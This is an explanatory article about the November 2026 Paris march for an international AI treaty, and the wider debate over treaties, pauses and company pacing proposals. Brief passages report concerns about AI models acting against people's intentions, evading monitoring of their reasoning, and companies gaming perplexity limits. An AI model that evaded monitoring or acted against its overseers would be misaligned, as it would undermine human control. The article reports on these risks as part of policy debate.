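# The Paris march against the AI race, November 2026

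## The Paris march of 14 November 2026

The French campaign group Pause IA called a march in Paris against the artificial intelligence (AI) race for Saturday 14 November 2026. Boero (2026) announced it on the technology site Clubic on 6 November, in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*. The marchers were to walk from the United States embassy to the Chinese embassy, a route whose symbolism Boero highlighted in the headline, to demand an international treaty to stop the race to develop AI.

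The AI race is the competition between companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable AI first. The American companies in it include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rivals Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The campaigners fear that the race will end in superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, but the marchers use the word in the narrower sense. A ban on superintelligence as the administration defines it would shut down the whole AI industry, including ordinary chatbots, which a ban in the marchers' sense would not affect.

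### The route and the date

*Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, a notice on the online activist calendar L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, gives the fullest programme. People were to gather at 11:00 near the US embassy, by the place de la Concorde, and set off at 11:30 along the Seine towards Alma. A second rally would begin at noon near the Chinese embassy on avenue George V. At 12:20 the march would move on to the Trocadéro, where the last rally would run from 12:40 to 13:00 on the parvis des Droits de l'Homme, the human rights esplanade facing the Eiffel Tower. The three rallies would take seventy minutes in total, and the two walks between them fifty.

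The organisers explained only the last of the three stops, the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. They presumably finished there to recall a time when governments that did not much like one another agreed on a text meant for everybody. The parallel is loose, since the marchers want a binding treaty and the declaration was not one.

An embassy is the closest a crowd in Paris can get to the American or Chinese government, and by stopping at both, the marchers would put the same demand to each. This would also have made it hard to portray the march as favouring one side. The notice does not mention the French government, and the organisers focused instead on the two presidents who could start a negotiation. This is a little surprising, because the group's profile on a French jobs site (makesense's *Pause IA*) says its purpose is to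 warn French citizens and public authorities about the grave dangers of the AI race and to get them to act against it.

Donald Trump was about to travel to Shenzhen, China, for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit on 18 and 19 November, and planned to meet Xi Jinping there. The organisers explicitly tied the march to this trip. They wanted Trump and Xi to agree to stop what they called the AI arms race, and 14 November was the last Saturday before the summit. On 19 November Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

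### Pause IA and Stop the AI Race

Accounts differ slightly on who organised the march. Boero credited Pause IA alone. L'Internaute's *Manifestations du 14 novembre* (2026), a press round-up of the day's protests, listed both Pause IA and a campaign named Stop the AI Race as having called the march. In the notice on the activist calendar, an unnamed "we" is organising the march with both. That "we" may be a third group, or somebody from one of the two may simply have worded the notice that way.

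Pause IA is a small French nonprofit association, run by volunteers with some paid leadership, with an address on the boulevard de Strasbourg in Paris. It is the French arm of PauseAI, an international campaign that started in the Netherlands in 2023. The association has its own board, but its director answers to the international leadership, according to PauseAI's job advertisement, *PauseIA France Director (Vacancy)*. The post was a twelve-month contract at €45,000 to €60,000 a year. The duties ranged from planning demonstrations to meeting members of parliament, and PauseAI would judge the director's success largely by the number of active members recruited. The association's founding date is unclear.

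Its best-known figure is Maxime Fournes, a former machine learning engineer who joined PauseAI in November 2023 after he became worried about the progress of AI models. Fournes directed the French association until around the end of 2025, when he became chief executive of the international body. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* credits him with protests that drew about thirty articles in the French press, and quotes him describing his opponents as people trying to build "a God-like entity that will basically most likely kill everyone". Clémence Peyrot, previously a campaign manager at the animal advocacy group PAZ, took over in France. Whether Peyrot still held the post at the time of the march is unconfirmed.

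The most useful document on the aims behind the march is a long fundraising essay by da Rui and Fournes, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Their final goal is to prevent catastrophe, and they think humanity should not build superintelligent systems until it knows how to keep them safe and under control. Their public demand is a pause on the development of advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately fixed in a binding international treaty. They write that the pause is a means to their goal and that they would support a better one if it turned up. But they argue that a movement needs a single clear demand and cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list of policy options, so the simplicity of the Paris march's slogan is deliberate.

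According to the same essay, PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, in more than fifteen countries, and its funds would last until October 2026, the month before the march. It is not known whether new donations had arrived by then. These figures cover the international body, not Pause IA or PauseAI US (a separate organisation with its own leadership), so they give only a rough idea of the resources behind the Paris march, but they suggest that those resources were modest.

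Da Rui and Fournes also say that PauseAI marches to show how many people care about the issue and how serious they are. The group tries to look mainstream and does not want to be taken for a rebel group. A two-hour walk ending on the human rights esplanade fits these aims well. Because the march is meant to show the size of the concerned public, the head count matters more than it would for a group that marches mainly to disrupt.

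Michaël Trazzi founded Stop the AI Race and organised the San Francisco march on 14 November, according to *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026), a report on Skai.gr, a Greek broadcaster's news site. The campaign's notices for its earlier marches don't give a founding date or a source of funds, but they trace its activity back to a protest at Google DeepMind in September 2025.

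Until the autumn of 2026 the campaign directed its demands at company bosses. Stop the AI Race (2026) called a march in San Francisco for 21 March, past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, to demand that the head of every major AI company commit publicly to a conditional pause. Each would promise to stop developing frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, if every other company credibly did the same and independent auditors checked. In its notice for a second march, planned for 27 June, Stop the AI Race (2026) repeated the demand almost unchanged and added that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would be open to such a pause. By November the campaign was asking presidents, whose governments could bind the companies, for a treaty.

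### What happened on the day

The Paris organisers announced marches for the same day in San Francisco, New York and Washington. Campaigners also called marches in Toronto and Montreal, which do not appear in the Paris notice.

Only the San Francisco protest has a published count. About 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters, Skai.gr reported the next morning. The site attributes its description of the chants to an Agence France-Presse (AFP) correspondent but gives no source for the head count, which probably also comes from AFP. The crowd called for the brakes and a slower pace, and shouted that it did not want a war of robots. One placard read that nobody wins a race to a cliff, and another that AI is a weapon of mass destruction. Trazzi told the crowd he feared that American and Chinese companies would soon develop an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone present, including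 him.

A demonstration of 150 people is small by ordinary standards but middling for this movement. Da Rui and Fournes describe a 300-person PauseAI protest in London as the largest AI safety protest up to the time of their essay. No attendance figures have been found for the other North American marches.

No account of how the Paris march went has turned up in French or English, though one may well exist. Attendance, speakers and any count by the police or the organisers are therefore unknown. For now, the timetable from the activist calendar shows only what the organisers planned.

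The last firm evidence of the march comes from listings published the evening before. On 13 November, L'Internaute listed it as running from the place de la Concorde to the Trocadéro between 11:00 and 13:00. The article opens with three other mobilisations in Paris: one against a bill that would presume police officers' use of their weapons to be legitimate, one against violence towards children, and a rally of the Gilets jaunes, the "yellow vest" protesters, over the cost of living. The AI march appears only further down, under the routes. The authorities expected between 30,000 and 60,000 people on the streets of Paris. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, forecast 50 to 60 marches across the country and announced that some 70,000 police and gendarmes would be on duty. He also warned prefects about unauthorised processions seeking confrontation.

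Coverage on the day appears to have followed the larger crowds. In *Lycéens et étudiants unis pour le climat et contre les violences policières*, Nacer (2026) wrote that evening about three Paris processions, separate from the AI march, that had decided to march together. They represented school and university students, the climate movement and opponents of police violence.

The lack of press coverage does not prove that the march failed. The day's main procession was to run from République to Nation, on the other side of the city, so reporters could have missed a respectable crowd walking peacefully along the Seine before lunch. The march could also have drawn forty people. The only available count is from San Francisco, and it is a poor guide to Paris. San Francisco is home to the AI companies and to many of the people who worry about them professionally, while the Paris march competed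 with several other protests that Saturday.

### A treaty rather than a unilateral pause

The movement wants a coordinated pause, though critics sometimes suppose it wants a unilateral one, in which one company or country halts while the others continue. Stop the AI Race told its marchers in March that slowing down requires coordination. Da Rui and Fournes agree that a unilateral pause is not a long-term answer. In San Francisco, Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, explained that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does.

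The demand for a treaty depends on the following reasoning. Suppose two developers both believe the race may end in disaster. Each would most like both to stop, but thinks it worst to stop alone, since the rival would then get there first and the danger would be no smaller. As long as each expects the other to carry on, both carry on, though both may be sincere when they say in public that they would rather not. They already accept the risk, but each lacks confidence that the other would stop.

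The conditional pause was an answer to this situation. If every company promises to stop provided that all the others do, and auditors can confirm that they have, no company risks stopping alone, so each gives up very little by making the promise.

But it works only if every developer prefers a joint stop to winning. A developer that would rather win, and considers the risk worth taking, will be glad to see the others stop and will carry on. Da Rui and Fournes think the actual race includes both kinds. They say some company leaders and policymakers stay in because they believe the race is inevitable and that things would go worse without them, while others are reckless and willing to gamble with everyone's lives. A credible promise from the rest might be enough to stop the first group, but it can't be expected to stop the second, which is the main reason for wanting something with legal force.

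The marchers want a binding AI treaty between states, under which each state would have to hold its own companies to the terms. The treaty would need verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are complying. It would also be harder to abandon than a company's promise, which management can drop when it likes. For example, Stop the AI Race complained in its June notice that in February Anthropic had quietly dropped a commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous.

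A treaty would be harder to reach than a pause between companies, though. Five or six company heads could in principle agree on a conditional pause in an afternoon, whereas a treaty needs two governments that distrust each other, and later many more. The campaigners also differ on what the treaty should do. In San Francisco they asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, while da Rui and Fournes want a moratorium on training the most capable systems, which would restrict companies much sooner. The Paris organisers asked Trump and Xi for an agreement to stop the arms race and did not specify its terms.

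## The case for a treaty to stop the race

Campaigners for a treaty fear that superintelligence could escape human control. They argue that no company or country can safely stop on its own, so only a binding agreement between the United States and China would remove the pressure to continue.

### Why the campaigners want a treaty

The fear of losing control comes from the way companies build AI. An automated training process, rather than a programmer, shapes a modern model's behaviour by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to know why the model made a particular choice, or set them by hand to give it a particular goal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a very capable system built this way could end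 up pursuing goals incompatible with human survival. Such a system might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

Trazzi worries especially about AI that can improve itself by doing AI research, and told reporters at the March protest that building it could lead to human extinction, according to the news site Futurism. PauseAI stresses that those building such systems admit they do not know how to control them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved the problem well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

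In its policy proposal, PauseAI adds that a superintelligence would be too powerful for any one company or country to control, even if somebody learned how to make it safe. The group also accepts that the control problem may have no solution, in which case nobody should ever train such a system. The pause could therefore be permanent, which makes the word "pause" a little misleading.

Many people in the AI industry agree with the marchers that it is difficult to stop alone. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes an open letter conceding that no company or country would slow down on its own. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

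Some Chinese researchers reason in the same way. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes specialised low-level code at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and expects AI to match his work within a year. Liu worries less about extinction than about losing his job and about American companies keeping the best AI for themselves, but he too wrote that he had no choice but to join the race. If he slacked off, or even sabotaged a training run, he wrote, other companies' models would improve anyway and end his career.

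Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was unimpressed by the insiders' letter. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, as quoted by The Next Web. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American labs slowed down. The marchers would probably agree that China wouldn't wait, which is why they want it to sign the treaty too.

Pause IA's undated essay *La faisabilité d'une pause* ("The feasibility of a pause") argues that a country regulating AI alone would face a national security threat from continued development in neighbouring countries. The country would then have to either prevent that development or give up its own rules.

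But the same essay says that a global agreement is not yet strictly necessary. A pause in the United States, or even in California alone, might be enough for now, because China and everyone else seemed to be far behind. This is hard to reconcile with a march to the Chinese embassy. The essay may be out of date, because in 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. If they are right, the march's demand makes more sense than a pause in the United States or California alone.

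Pause IA also points to human cloning. Some sixty countries have banned it wholly or partly since a non-binding United Nations declaration, and there is no confirmed case of anyone having cloned a human. The essay suggests that national bans might also be enough for other dangerous technologies. The precedent is encouraging but not close, because no country expected to fall behind its rivals by banning cloning.

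Other groups want a treaty too. Rufo Guerreschi leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after a failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. He lists PauseAI Global and the campaign site AITreaty.org among its ten member organisations. He tries to interest Trump by promising him a legacy worth a hundred Nobel Peace Prizes.

### A two-country example

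An example with invented numbers illustrates why the campaigners insist on an agreement, and why it would need inspection. Two countries each choose whether to stop or continue. If both stop, each gets 3 points. If both continue, each gets 2. If one continues alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

Each country then does better by continuing, whatever the other does. If the other stops, continuing earns 4 points instead of 3, and if the other continues, it earns 2 instead of 1. So both continue and get 2 points each, though they would have got 3 each if both had stopped, a situation known as the prisoner's dilemma.

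Now suppose that AI development is dangerous. If either country continues, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which each country loses 10 points, even one that stopped. With p at 20%, every outcome except a joint stop becomes 2 points worse on average for each country.

| Outcome | No danger | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both continue | 2 each | 0 each |
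| One continues alone | 4 for it, 1 for the other | 2 for it, −1 for the other |

If a country expects the other to stop, it now does better by stopping too, since 3 is more than 2. This is true whenever p is above 10%, because 4 − 10p is then less than 3. But if it expects the other to continue, it does better by continuing, however large p is, because it faces the catastrophe either way and only gives up a point by stopping.

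How confident does a country have to be before it stops? Call its estimate of the chance that the other will stop q. Stopping costs 1 point whatever the other does. It also avoids an expected loss of 10p, but only if the other country stops as well, so the expected benefit is 10pq. A country should therefore stop only if

10pq > 1, or q > 1/(10p).

At p = 20%, it should stop only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to stop. That threshold falls to 20% at p = 50% and rises to 83% at p = 12%.

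Two governments could therefore agree that there is a one in five chance of catastrophe, want to stop, and still race, because each thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other will stop. Convincing them that AI is dangerous would help, but they would also have to trust each other. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that the heads of AI companies are in roughly this position, according to openparliament.ca. He said they are scared of what they are about to build and would like something to defuse the race, but generally don't believe that anything can.

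Inspection can replace some of the trust. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, early enough for the other country to resume work and end up where it would have been had neither stopped, then at p = 20% a country needs to be only 20% confident that the other will stop, rather than 50%. If inspectors caught more than half, even a government that saw no danger in AI would do best to keep the agreement as long as the other side did. This matters because Washington and Beijing may never agree on how large p is.

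The example is simplified, because several companies build AI, not countries. Stop The AI Race recalled in its June notice that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said he would "figure something out" if it were only him and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. With five or six companies, each has to trust all the others unless governments bind them by law.

Other countries could also join the race later. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped without making others stop too, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. So the two countries would have to agree on how to deal with the others.

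The two countries are also not equal. The leading country might expect 5 points from continuing alone, in which case it would prefer to stop only if p exceeded 20%, even if it were certain that the other country would stop. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up America's technological lead, and some Americans will consider that lead worth far more than a point.

The biggest weakness in the campaigners' argument is the assumption that one country racing alone is as dangerous as two. A developer with no rival close behind might take more care. In this example, it would be worth one country stopping without a treaty if that cut the chance of catastrophe by more than ten percentage points.

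### What a treaty would contain

A treaty that did what the marchers ask would be long and intrusive. The fullest attempt at one is the draft by Scher and colleagues, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. They published the draft, which has fifteen articles and a commentary, in November 2025. As far as is known, the marchers have not endorsed it.

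Its first article forbids anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, but most of the text concerns the steps that might lead there. The main tool is a limit on compute, the processing power used to train an AI, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetical steps. Each country would have to ban:

- training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros);
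- further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP;
- keeping more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities;
- research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train.

These limits are strict. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about thirty models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, ten times the limit, starting with GPT-4. Under the draft, OpenAI could keep running GPT-4 but could not train it again. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as precedent for setting a cap below what already exists.

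The research ban is the most unusual part. The drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they include the ban because training methods keep improving. They use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the draft's limit. At the estimated rate of improvement, somebody could have trained an equally good model within the limit about fifteen months later. A limit on compute alone would allow more capable models every year, until people could train dangerous ones on ordinary home computers.

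Much would stay legal under the draft treaty. People could keep using today's chatbots, and anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without asking permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code, give supervised access to its data, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft also allows exceptions, sometimes above the general limit, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

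Two bodies would run the treaty. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus, and a technical body would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

If a state or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, the parties could impose trade restrictions and freeze assets. As a last resort, they could carry out cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities. They could also use these measures against countries that never signed, because the drafters believe a superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone. Some of those who walked to the Trocadéro to call for peace between two great powers may not have intended to support military strikes on data centres.

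The draft would be less effective if the United States or China cheated. Both would sit on the council, which acts by consensus and so could hardly rule against either. In practice, each would rely on its own intelligence services to catch the other, and on the threat to resume. The two-country example has the same structure, and it works only if cheating is discovered in time.

The agreement has no end date. The drafters would keep it until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of researchers solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). A conference would review the agreement every three years. A country could leave on twelve months' notice, but during that time it would have to cooperate with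 any steps the others took to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

In an August 2025 talk about the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the speaker argues that if American companies instead race ahead of China and use their lead to work on safety, they will have only a couple of months for that work. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they propose a longer one because they would rather have a treaty that leaders can end early than one that runs out too soon.

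Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a sixteen-page version under the same title in July 2026. They still thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they still saw no political will to do so. MIRI does not expect anyone to sign the whole text at once. It proposes that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each starts to track its own chips. They would then set up direct lines between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. If MIRI is right about the order, the most the marchers could reasonably have hoped for from a single meeting between Trump and Xi was the first step.

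### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support for doing it. Many people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon.

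Such an unusual mix of people could support the statement because it is so short. People who disagree about almost everything else can agree to a ban in principle without agreeing on who would inspect data centres. Da Rui and Fournes chose a single demand for their movement for the same reason.

The law firm DDG notes that the word "prohibition" implies a binding legal ban rather than an ethical recommendation. But the statement does not specify who would judge whether its two conditions had been met, or how. The draft treaty is much more precise about what it bans, but it does not include public support among its conditions for ending the halt. It would leave that decision to governments, in particular the two on the council, which is a gap for a movement that wants democratic control of AI.

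### Whether "stop" is too vague to legislate

Some critics doubt that anyone could turn the demand into law. In the essay *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?* ("An AI pause between what and what?"), the French journalist Noyon (2026) reports the sceptics' complaint that terms such as "artificial general intelligence" have no clear definition. "Superintelligence" is no clearer. It is hard to ban something that does not exist yet, especially if nobody can say when it has arrived.

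Scher and colleagues answer by having inspectors count operations instead of judging whether a model is superintelligent. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, but it would treat any unauthorised AI development that broke the training rules as an attempt to build superintelligence. They point out that treaties often use numerical caps to avoid arguments over wording, and cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A limit in FLOP would also avoid confusion with the Trump administration's broader use of "super intelligence".

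This is a good answer as far as training is concerned. The drafters admit that the numbers are guesses and that nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model. But a somewhat arbitrary limit can still be clear. Legislators set speed limits without knowing the exact speed at which a given driver will crash.

The answer works less well for research, where there is nothing to count. The draft would restrict work on training methods that "would significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and an official would have to decide what counts as significant, often before anyone had run the experiment. The technical body could publish and update lists of restricted methods, but a new method would not be on them. AI companies can also afford good lawyers, who could argue over the meaning of "significantly" for years.

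## The case for slowing down through companies and national rules

Some people agree with the marchers that AI is moving too fast but don't want a treaty banning superintelligence. The most influential of them run companies in the race. On 30 November 2026, sixteen days after the march, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both published plans for slowing down, and both intend to keep building AI.

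### Anthropic's delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced several voluntary measures and outlined a possible law. The main measure was a delay to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict vast amounts of text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company had put off the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to safety-related projects.

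The company promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones.

Amodei thinks that stopping AI development altogether is infeasible, and he wouldn't want it anyway. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits in medicine and science, and believes that people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

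Amodei thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train, test and inspect their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In the two-country example, the chance of catastrophe was the same whoever raced. If Amodei is right, a careful leader lowers that chance, so it matters a great deal who is ahead.

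Amodei also thinks a careful company can improve its rivals through a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this mechanism but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He adds that by racing to superintelligence, Anthropic makes others race too. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

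His outline for a law goes well beyond what Anthropic has promised. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The government could block a release, or even an internal training run, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In most cases states could pass stricter laws, and a company that followed the rules would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

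Two months before this outline appeared, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. The November essay partly meets this objection because a government would make the final decisions, though under rules first sketched by the head of the leading company.

### How much time these steps would buy

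The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives this estimate and says it is probably slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Presumably it will start the run in January with better methods than it had in November, and make up most of the lost time.

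Waiting periods do better, at least if companies keep them up as AI takes over more of the research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence. The table combines its results with Lifland's.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
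|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Research continues during a wait, using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, and the 14 days that Anthropic has promised would gain about a tenth.

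*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes something stronger. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and research on making AI more capable could take no more than 15% of the total. In Larsen and Dean's example company, it takes 64%. The freed compute would go to safety research and to serving customers, so the companies could keep earning money. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's draft treaty.

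All these numbers deserve some caution. The estimates are not independent, because Larsen, Dean and Lifland publish with the AI Futures Project, and Gould and Bostock used its model. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is wide, and he favours a pause. The ranking is more believable than the exact figures, since a rule that limits research all year should slow it more than starting one training run late.

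### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want all leading companies to accept limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people need AI for science, medicine and national security, and that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

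Under the proposal, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

To apply such limits, the companies need a common measure of ability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … up to pₙ, then

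perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better, so a limit would be a floor that companies agreed not to go below. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, called the loss.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from learning to predict text, and that other techniques mostly harness it. If so, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, gives some warning of new abilities before anyone thinks to test for them. He expects transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki proposes that companies stay at an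 agreed level until they have, for example, a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

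Kaplan also worries that a company could cheat by changing its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

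A smaller problem is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one company splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125. The average loss per token is 1 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so the second model wrongly looks better. Davidmanheim thinks this would put Anthropic's models misleadingly close to any limit. The companies could fix this fairly easily by measuring loss per character.

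The gains from later training are harder to deal with. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as among the best models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov is unsure of, a fixed perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

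Altman and Brockman leave out the most contentious details: where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, and what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a bit harsh, because outsiders could hold OpenAI to a limit with a named measure, though only once somebody sets the number.

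### The White House accord and the Public Citizen suit

The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Amodei writes that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his own plan for evaluators inside companies. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Companies could meet these deadlines without slowing down, though auditors would be useful if a later rule required a slowdown.

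On 12 November, two days before the march, the American consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

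This is an ingenious way around the problem of stopping alone. If a judge ordered all five companies to stop at once, none would have to trust the others. But laws on business practices may not support such a sweeping order, and it would leave the American companies' Chinese rivals free to continue.

### The antitrust problem

Competition law makes it risky for the companies to agree on a slowdown among themselves. When rivals agree to produce less, or to release products later, customers usually pay more for less, so American antitrust law treats such agreements harshly. Safety concerns alone do not excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, even though it argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

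AI companies already face a case of this kind. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The same four companies were also sued for not stopping, and the two suits came within two months of each other.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

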